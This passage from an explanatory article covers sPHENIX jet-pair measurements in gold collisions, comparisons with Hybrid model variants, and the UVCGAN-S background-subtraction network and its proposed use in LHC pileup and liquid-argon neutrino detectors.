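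The main jet result from gold collisions is the jet-pair measurement mentioned above, which showed that the two jets' momenta become less balanced in more central collisions. sPHENIX calls it the first heavy-ion jet measurement at RHIC with full calorimeters. It used jets with R = 0.3 and 0.1 inverse nanobarns of data from 2024, about 1.5% of the amount now available.

Go compared this result with four versions of the Hybrid model, with and without a plasma wake and with and without scattering off individual plasma particles. All four agreed with the data. More data and wider jets might help distinguish the versions, and UVCGAN-S improves most on the older methods for wide jets.

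sPHENIX does not appear to have used the network for a measurement. It isn't on Park's list, and the oxygen analysis used an iterative method to estimate its background. In May 2026, Li presented training on real sPHENIX data as a future step, and in July Go still described the network as a "proof-of-principle" trained on simulation.

### Proposed uses in other experiments

Go and colleagues suggest that the method could work wherever a signal and a background overlap in an image. They name proton collisions, neutrino detectors and other imaging systems in nuclear and particle physics, but report no tests on any of them.

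At the LHC, many proton collisions can happen at almost the same time, and their particles overlap in the detector. The background collection could contain ordinary collisions, and the signal collection could contain interesting collisions recorded when there was little overlap. The number of overlapping collisions changes during a run, so the training images would have to cover the whole range.

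Some neutrino detectors record images of particle tracks in liquid argon, where tracks from cosmic rays can cross those from a neutrino. These detectors can easily record pure background while the neutrino beam is off. But cosmic rays constantly reach detectors near the surface, so images of pure signal would probably have to come from simulation.
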